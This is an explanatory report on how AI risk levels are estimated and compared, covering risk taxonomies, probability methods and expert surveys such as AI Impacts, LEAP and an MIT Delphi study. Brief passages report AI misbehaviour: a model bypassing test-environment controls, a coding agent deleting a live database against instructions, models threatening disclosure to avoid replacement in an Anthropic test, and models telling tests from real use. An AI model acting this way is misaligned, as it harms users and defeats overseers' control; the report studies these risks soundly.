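# Assessing and comparing AI risk levels: malicious use, misalignment and systemic harm

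## What a risk level is and where judgement enters

Assessing AI risk means estimating how likely AI is to cause a given harm, how bad the harm would be, and how sure anyone can be of either estimate. A funder or regulator with one budget may have to compare the risks of a terrorist getting help from a chatbot, an AI system pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and economic and political power slowly concentrating in a few hands. No single body of data covers all three. Police and journalists record frauds, laboratories record odd behaviour in tests, and statistical offices record jobs and wages.

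Engineers in other industries have made such estimates for half a century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the results. This method works when people can list in advance the ways a machine fails. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system, because millions of people use it in ways its makers never thought of. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, though lawmakers in the EU and California already call on developers for such assessments.

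### Scenarios, likelihoods and severities

In finance, "risk" can mean no more than the uncertainty of a return. Safety engineers mean something closer to the everyday word. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take their definition from Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk by three things: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The whole risk of a technology is then a set of such triplets,

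R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the harm if it happens. The drafters of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, kept the last two parts. Their definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the probability of harm with its severity.

A risk level has to state the likelihood and the severity of a defined harm separately, and how uncertain both are. Multiplying likelihood by severity and adding up the products gives a single number, but very different risks can then look the same. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, and few governments would treat them alike. Uncertainty has to be stated because two assessors may both say 2% and mean different things, if one is sure of the figure to within a percentage point and the other would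 not be surprised if the truth were 0.01% or 20%.

Much of what developers publish does not give a risk level. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score, such as the share of hacking exercises a model solves, measures a source of risk. Estimating the risk itself also requires knowing who would use the model, against which targets, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do.

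### Three kinds of risk, and other ways to divide them

Malicious-use risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and gain access to accounts, information or money. This example appears in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment by a large and mostly Chinese group of companies, institutes and academics.

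Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. The same assessment cites an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026, in which a model bypassed the controls of a test environment and affected real infrastructure.

Systemic risk is the risk of harm from AI's combined effects on economies, institutions and competition, with no single culprit or faulty system. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, found that a few suppliers dominate the chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. Each bank may be making a sensible choice when it signs up with one of these suppliers, but when many banks rely on the same one, a single outage can hit many of them at once.

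*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, divides AI risks in nearly the same way, by who or what is mainly responsible. Grey and Segerie divide them this way because the cause of a risk shows where someone could intervene. A developer can close a would-be attacker's account, but that does not fix a model whose training went wrong, and neither closing accounts nor fixing training addresses harm to a labour market.

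They also warn that most real cases will mix causes. Suppose commercial rivalry pushes a company to release a system early, the system turns out to pursue the wrong goal, and a criminal makes use of it. An assessor who includes that disaster under all three headings and then adds the three risks together counts it three times. If malicious use carries a 3% chance of disaster and misalignment 2%, the chance of at least one is between 3%, if every misalignment disaster is also a misuse disaster, and 5%, if the two never coincide.

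Other divisions of AI risk are in use, and numbers estimated under one can't be applied directly to another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science for governments, uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunctions" is wider than misalignment. It includes loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but also unreliability, such as invented facts, flawed code and bad advice. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although its user had asked it to pause changes. This was a malfunction, but it was misalignment only if the agent was pursuing some aim of its own rather than making a mistake, and a log of its commands may not be enough to tell which.

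The World Internet Conference group instead sorts risks by impact into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. The last area describes severity more than cause. It includes both loss of control and easier access to dangerous capabilities, so an AI-assisted biological attack could be classified there or under misuse.

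Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications, which they judged uncoordinated and inconsistent. They sorted the risks both by cause (human or AI, intended or not, before or after deployment) and by subject, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. The coding by cause is a fair test of any division like the one above. For 20% of the entries, the original document did not clearly attribute the risk to either a human or an AI system, and for 31% it did not make clear whether the harm was intended. None of the 65 documents covered all 24 subdomains, and the average was eight, so an assessor who starts from any single published list will probably miss some risks.

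The term most likely to mislead is "systemic risk", because it has a different meaning in EU law. The EU AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of their reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page includes intentional misuse, failures of control "relating to alignment with human intent", weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers who follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must always assess as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In this report's terms, most of these are malicious-use or misalignment risks.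 A company could therefore assess all four carefully without estimating how its models affect employment.

The legal sense is also narrower in one respect, because it covers only risks from general-purpose models. If many simple trading programs together brought down a market, economists would call it a systemic failure, but it would fall outside the Act's definition. From here on, "systemic risk" has the economic and social sense unless otherwise stated.

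### Probabilities for things that have not happened

For common harms, a probability can be an observed frequency. If 40 of 10,000 customers lost money to cloned voices last year, 0.4% is a reasonable starting figure for this year. That figure is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in a comparable set of past cases. Deciding which cases are comparable takes judgement, such as whether to include people who never answer unknown numbers, or the years before voice cloning was cheap. For an AI system that permanently escapes human control, there are no past cases.

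This leaves subjective probability, a number for how strongly an assessor believes that an event will happen. A bet can give this number meaning. Someone whose probability is 1% should be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that costs 1 euro and pays 100 euros if the event occurs.

Such numbers are opinions, but others can check them if the assessor makes enough of them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely, about one in ten happens. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,

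Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Take ten questions of which one comes true. A forecaster who said 10% every time scores 0.09, and one who said 30% every time scores 0.13. Good calibration is still not the same as knowledge. The forecaster with 0.09 had no idea which of the ten events would happen, and someone who had said 90% for that one and 1% for the rest would have scored about 0.001.

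Brier scores do little to separate good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. The forecasts differ tenfold, but it would take a great many comparable questions to tell which was better.

Assessors also need a way to revise a number when evidence comes in. Bayes' rule does this most simply in odds:

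odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Say an assessor gives a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, to the hypothesis that a model has a hidden goal. A test then finds behaviour that she thinks is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. This multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3 in 102, or about 2.9%. A colleague who started at 10% and agrees on the factor of three arrives at 25% after the same test, and neither has made a mistake. A second test with the same ratio would take her to about 8%, but only if it is independent of the first, and two tests by the same laboratory on the same model may not be.

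### What evidence each kind of risk has

Misuse leaves the most traces. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors media reports of AI incidents and hazards. According to the World Internet Conference group, the monitor held about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. These counts make a poor base rate because there is no matching count of AI uses to divide them by. Software also gathers and sorts the press reports, so the counts change with editors' interest and collection methods as well as with harm.

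The records are also sparser for the gravest harms. For biological and chemical weapons, assessors rely on capability tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices real help. That is a reason for caution, but it does not establish how likely an attack is, and it remains hard to say how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back.

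Evidence about misalignment comes mostly from testing how models behave, together with theory about what goals training might produce. In a 2025 test by Anthropic's researchers, set in a fictional company, models from several developers threatened to disclose sensitive information to prevent their own replacement. This shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situation. Reassuring results are also weak evidence, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note. If a misaligned model would pass a safety test nine times in ten and a sound one would always pass, a pass lowers an estimated 1% probability of misalignment only to about 0.9%.

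Systemic harm shows up, if at all, in social and economic indicators, where it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. Between June 2022 and June 2026, employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties grew in the same industries. This pattern suggests that AI may have played a part, but the Bank of Korea's researchers could not separate its effect from other changes in hiring. Before assessors could measure a loss of public trust or a concentration of power, they would have to agree on what to count.

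The amount of evidence for a risk is a bad guide to its size. An assessor who ranks risks by the number of records will put fraud first, because fraud is frequent and its victims report it.

### Where judgement enters

Jackson and colleagues observe that in work on catastrophic AI risk both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters are in dispute. Those are two of the six points at which an assessor has to choose. Take the question of how likely attackers with AI help are to cause a deadly blackout, with figures invented for the purpose:

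- The event itself. "Deadly" may mean one death or a thousand, and the period may end next year or in 2050.
- Severity weights. To set the blackout beside a lasting loss of junior jobs, someone must decide how many lost careers weigh as much as a death.
- The causal model. If the attack needs four independent steps, each with a 10% chance, it succeeds once in 10,000 tries. If success at the first step marks a skilled attacker, who then has an even chance at each of the other three, the figure is 1.25%, or 125 times as much. Published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this sort of dependence, according to Touzet and colleagues.
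- Parameter values. In the independent version, raising each step from 10% to 20% multiplies the result by 16.
- The choice of experts. Grid engineers, security researchers and professional forecasters each know a different part of the problem, and whoever draws up the invitations has some influence on the answer.
- The rule of combination. If one expert says 0.1% and another 10%, their ordinary average is about 5%, while their geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 1%.

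## Fixing the event, the threshold and the date

Published estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster range from just above zero to more than 95%. They differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because people are answering different questions. An assessor has to separate these two causes before comparing estimates.

### What individuals have said

Such a figure is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists several: Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, at more than 0%; Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25%; Elon Musk at 10–30%; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at more than 80%; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at more than 95%. The list gives no dates and doesn't quote the speakers, and Altman's "more than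 0%" is consistent with every other figure on it.

Even careful users of the term p(doom) mean different things by it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that it typically refers to the probability of human extinction this century. They distinguish this from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Someone who thinks such AI has a 60% chance of arriving this century, and that extinction has a 25% chance if it does, has a p(doom) of about 15% but could honestly quote either 15% or 25%. Existential risk is broader than extinction risk because, in the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which Growiec and Prettner use, it also includes futures in which people survive but remain permanently stuck in a drastically worse state.

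In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." This is relatively precise for such a statement, because it specifies both the event, the death of all humans, and the deadline, about September 2036. Shendruk quotes the post correctly but then describes it as a chance of destruction by 2030. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the right period in the article, but the summary above it uses "this decade".

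That slip changes the claim a good deal. If the risk were the same every year, a probability p over t years would become, over T years,

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over the coming decade means about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% risk by the end of 2030 means about 22% over the decade. But the yearly risk is unlikely to be constant. If the danger comes from systems more capable than today's, most of it falls in the later years, and Hubinger's figure could imply a risk well below 4% by the end of 2030.

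At about the same time, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a one in ten chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. He seems to have been judging a figure already in the news, so counting him as a second, independent source for 10% would be a mistake.

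Other statements leave out the date, add a condition or give no number. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, but gives no year. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put extinction at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. His overall probability could be much lower. If he thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and expected either to cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 40%. The researcher Paul Christiano gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which people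 might survive.

Such statements also come from people who chose to speak. Irving's 50% appears in a series of interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, conducted with current and former laboratory staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade concedes it approached people through its own contacts and that mostly those with something to say agreed to be interviewed.

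### One question put to many researchers

A survey at least gives many people the same wording. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled researchers who publish at top AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the first round gave a 5% probability to human-level AI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example. The 2023 round received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Newspapers most often quote its question about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

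The answers in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* date from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%.

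The mean and median differ so much because the answers are skewed. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the quartiles in the December 2024 survey were 1%, 10% and 25%, and answers in the top quarter went as high as 100%. Five hypothetical answers of 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55% show the same pattern, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2%. If the most worried respondent answers 90% instead of 55%, the mean rises to 25.2% and the median stays at 10%. The mean therefore depends heavily on how extreme the most worried researchers are, while the median is the middle researcher's answer.

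The doubling of the median probably overstates how far opinion moved. People like round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median tends to jump from one to the other. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had lowered their answers from that range to 5%, the pooled median would have been below 10%.

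These researchers all answered the same question, yet a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, so differing questions can't explain all of the published spread. Some of the disagreement among these researchers may come from different readings of "severe disempowerment" and from the lack of a date, but better questions will not remove all of it.

The survey shows how wording affects answers, because AI Impacts tried several versions of the question on the same population. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the median was 5% on three versions and 10% on the fourth. One of the 5% versions added the words "within the next 100 years", which did not change the median. The 10% version named a cause, human inability to control future AI systems. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, because any disaster that comes about because people cannot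 control advanced AI is also a disaster that AI advances cause. Perhaps respondents found the danger easier to believe in when they could picture a particular way for it to happen. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the version, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

Wording shifts the dates even further. In the December 2024 answers, researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds of every occupation being automated by 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts finds the 56-year gap hard to explain, though differences in definition and question format may account for part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about human-level AI, counts such framing effects among the main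 weaknesses of expert surveys. They also matter for risk, since respondents asked about extinction "once AI can do all human work" must choose between the two readings.

Comparisons across surveys are even weaker. At a public event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the 5% that researchers gave in 2023 and lists four differences: the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, they offered ranges instead of a blank space, more than two years had passed, and the audience had chosen to attend. It is not known how much of the gap each difference explains.

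The AI Impacts sample has limits. The 51% who gave at least 10% were about 760 people, fewer than 4% of those AI Impacts wrote to. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, which would push the figures up, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility of an alarmist bias in the 2023 round. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about deepfakes. Estimates from language models don't help either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*,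 Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, which Kauk thinks likely reflects their training data, including published polls.

### One panel and two thresholds

The best way to see how a severity threshold affects people's answers is to ask the same people about two thresholds in one survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) did this in its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its members are AI experts, superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on resolved questions) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

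The panel considered the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. It also considered a far larger catastrophe, with AI as the direct cause, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That is more than 800 million people. For this the Institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and under rapid AI progress, and the experts' medians were:

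| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050, the same experts gave 62% at the lower threshold and between 1% and 5% at the higher one. Changing only the threshold reduced the estimate by a factor of between 12 and 62. A newspaper could accurately report this panel's forecasts under the headline "Experts expect AI disaster" or "Experts see AI catastrophe as unlikely".

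The word "catastrophe" doesn't specify a threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the estimated probability of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, was above 10%. In LEAP, $100 billion in losses is enough to qualify as a smaller-scale harm event.

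Changing the date has a similar effect. Experts gave one chance in four that the lesser event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031, and an even chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying gives

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

or roughly 15% by 2031, and about 31% by 2035. The 15% compares with between 0.08% and 1% for the loss of a tenth of humanity by 2030.

This multiplication is only approximate, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose that, of three experts, Anna gives the event a 20% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens, a 50% chance of happening by 2031. Ben's figures are 60% and 10%, and Chloe's are 90% and 25%. The two medians, 60% and 25%, multiply to 15%, but the experts' own probabilities for 2031 are 10%, 6% and 22.5%, which have a median of 10%. The calculation also takes "if it happens" to mean "if it happens by 2050". Someone with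 the individual answers could do the calculation properly by multiplying each expert's two figures before taking the median.

The Institute estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century by dividing each respondent's figure for AI by that respondent's figure for all causes combined, then taking the median. AI's share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

### What a condition does to a forecast

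In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' probability of catastrophe is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for both 2050 and 2100, and this is the ratio the Institute presents. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, but the probability in the slow scenario is very small.

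An overall probability depends on how likely each scenario is. With only these two, for simplicity,

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow)

An assessor who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely arrives at 1.8% for 2050, and one who thinks it is 70% likely arrives at 3.8%. Both accept every number in the table, but their results differ by a factor of about two because they disagree about the pace of technology.

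The fivefold ratio also partly reflects weak regulation rather than speed alone, because governments probably did little to slow AI in a world where it has advanced rapidly by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts are low partly because they assume this response, so they don't prove that rules are unnecessary.

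### Cause, and who decides

An assessor also has to specify how directly AI must cause the harm. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the lesser event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, then from military systems, then from transport accidents and deliberate weaponization. The 62% therefore covers malicious use, plain malfunction and possibly misalignment, and cannot be compared with an estimate for any one of them.

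At the higher threshold, some forecasters held that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. They disagreed partly about what counts as a cause. Suppose a terrorist releases an engineered virus after a chatbot helped with one step of the laboratory work. AI contributed, but the immediate cause was the terrorist's release of the virus. If any contribution is enough to count a catastrophe as caused by AI, AI's share of catastrophic risk will grow as people use AI for more things, even if the world becomes no more dangerous.

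Someone must be able to decide afterwards whether the event happened. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because the models had already been released, although many people would call it a restriction on safety grounds.

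Forecasts are easy to misread when the forecasters themselves will judge the outcome. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of rapid progress until readers objected. A comment under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. An expert would answer 23% if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", but also if they saw a 23% chance that everyone would and a 77% chance that no one would. The probability that most of the panel will choose "rapid" is zero in the first case and 23% in the second.

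Harm that builds up gradually is also hard to judge against a threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and even with slow AI progress the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. At that rate, total losses from the start of 2026 would pass $100 billion before 2030. AI will not be behind all of these losses. No single fraud comes near the threshold, so the AI-related losses would count only if many small frauds can together be treated as one "event".

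A usable question therefore specifies seven things. The right-hand column shows them for the deadly blackout in the previous section, though another assessor might choose differently.

| To fix | Choices to make | For the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happens, and to whom | Attackers cut the public electricity supply in an EU country |
| Threshold | How much harm, over what period, and whether separate incidents add up | At least 50 deaths within 30 days, from one attack |
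| Cause | Whether AI must be the proximate cause or only a contributing one | Contributing: investigators find that AI did work the attackers could not have done in time |
| Date | First and last day | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031 |
| AI progress | All cases together, or a stated scenario | Two forecasts, one for slow and one for rapid progress |
| Countermeasures | Current rules only, or whatever rules may come | Whatever rules may come |
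| Judge | Who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if the evidence is missing | A panel of three grid-security specialists, named in advance, working from official reports; "no" if they cannot establish AI's part |

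## Putting different harms on one severity scale

A threshold such as 50 deaths settles whether a single event counts, but it doesn't help an assessor compare a blackout that kills 50 people with a wave of fraud that costs savers $5 billion, or with a government that uses AI to rig an election. Ranking these harms requires a single scale, and they have no natural common unit. Statisticians can count deaths and add up dollars, but they have no agreed way to measure lost rights or damaged institutions. Even with perfect measurements, the assessor would have to make a value judgment about how many dollars, or how much lost freedom, would be as bad as one death.

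How much a death weighs against a financial loss can decide which of two risks ranks higher. Suppose that one AI risk has an expected toll of 100 deaths and another an expected loss of $5 billion. The two are equally bad if a death weighs as much as a $50 million loss, and the first is worse if a death weighs more. People who agree on every fact can therefore rank these risks differently.

### The MIT Delphi study

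Few surveys have tried to compare very different kinds of AI risk. Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, did so in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers emailed people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and put up a public form where experts could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited by the first two routes, 163 (20%) took part, so up to 109 of the 272 came through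 the networks and the public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do.

The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Restricting the ratings this way keeps out uninformed guesses, but a comparison between two risks is then partly a comparison between two groups of experts, each of which may think its own field especially dangerous.

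For each risk, experts had 100 points to spread over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. An expert who was unsure could put 30 points on "substantial", 40 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic", and divide the rest between the lowest two levels. The researchers defined every level in ten areas of harm. Three of the ten show how the scale works:

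| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
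| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, MIT FutureTech told experts to rate the risk at the highest level that any type of harm reached.

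Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic and cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept this description short and accept that different experts may have pictured different policies.

### What the experts answered

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, followed by misalignment.

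| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity (1–5) | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophic harm, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
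| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | 125 | No higher than 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

The percentages are averages of the experts' subjective probabilities. The intervals show how much an average might change with another group of similar experts, but not how far the whole group might be from the truth. Even without that second source of error, the intervals for all five top risks overlap. For misalignment, Saeri and colleagues report a fall of 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% before mitigation.

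These categories do not match the division into malicious use, misalignment and systemic risk. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from an AI system's abilities, whether the cause is a criminal, a misaligned system or an accidental failure. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is malicious use, while competitive dynamics and power centralization are mostly systemic. An AI that helps to make a bioweapon could come under either of the first two headings in the table. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against combining the percentages into one figure.

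With mitigations, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and power centralization and unemployment with inequality at 11% each. Environmental harm and weapons received the same estimate, but 34 experts rated environmental harm and 84 rated weapons. All 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Part of that minimum may come from the format, since people who are shown five boxes tend to put something in each.

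### Five risks in a near-tie

The order of the top five risks is practically meaningless because their means range only from 3.44 to 3.49. If the average expert on false information had moved 5 of the 100 points from "substantial" to "severe", that risk would have tied with the highest-scoring ones.

The mean also depends on a choice about the steps between levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that it multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results:

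mean severity = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

With probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, for example, the mean is 2.55. The formula treats the step from "negligible" to "minor" as equal to the step from "severe" to "catastrophic". In money, though, each level up to "severe" starts at 100 times the level below it, and "catastrophic" starts at 1,000 times "severe". A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm has a mean of 3, and so does a risk that is equally likely to do "negligible" or "catastrophic" harm. The first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times as much.

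If each level instead weighs 100 times as much as the one below, the chance of catastrophe almost entirely determines the ranking, because each percentage point of it counts as much as certain "severe" harm. Misalignment, with about a 17% chance of catastrophe, then ranks above false information, with 12.8%. With equal steps between levels, false information ranks at least level with misalignment on the same forecasts.

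The same study also asked for priorities directly. All 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks but not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may name risks outside their field that happen to be in the news, or that they may care about things the severity scale leaves out.

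### What a death is worth on different scales

The bottom of the "catastrophic" level is 1 million deaths or $100 billion. Dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied exchange rate of $100,000 per death. The same division works for any threshold that names both:

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study, top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
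| MIT study, bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| MIT study, bottom of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| California's SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP, lesser event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its threshold of 50 people, so $20 million per death is only a rough figure. Saeri and colleagues cite the question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as a check on their results.

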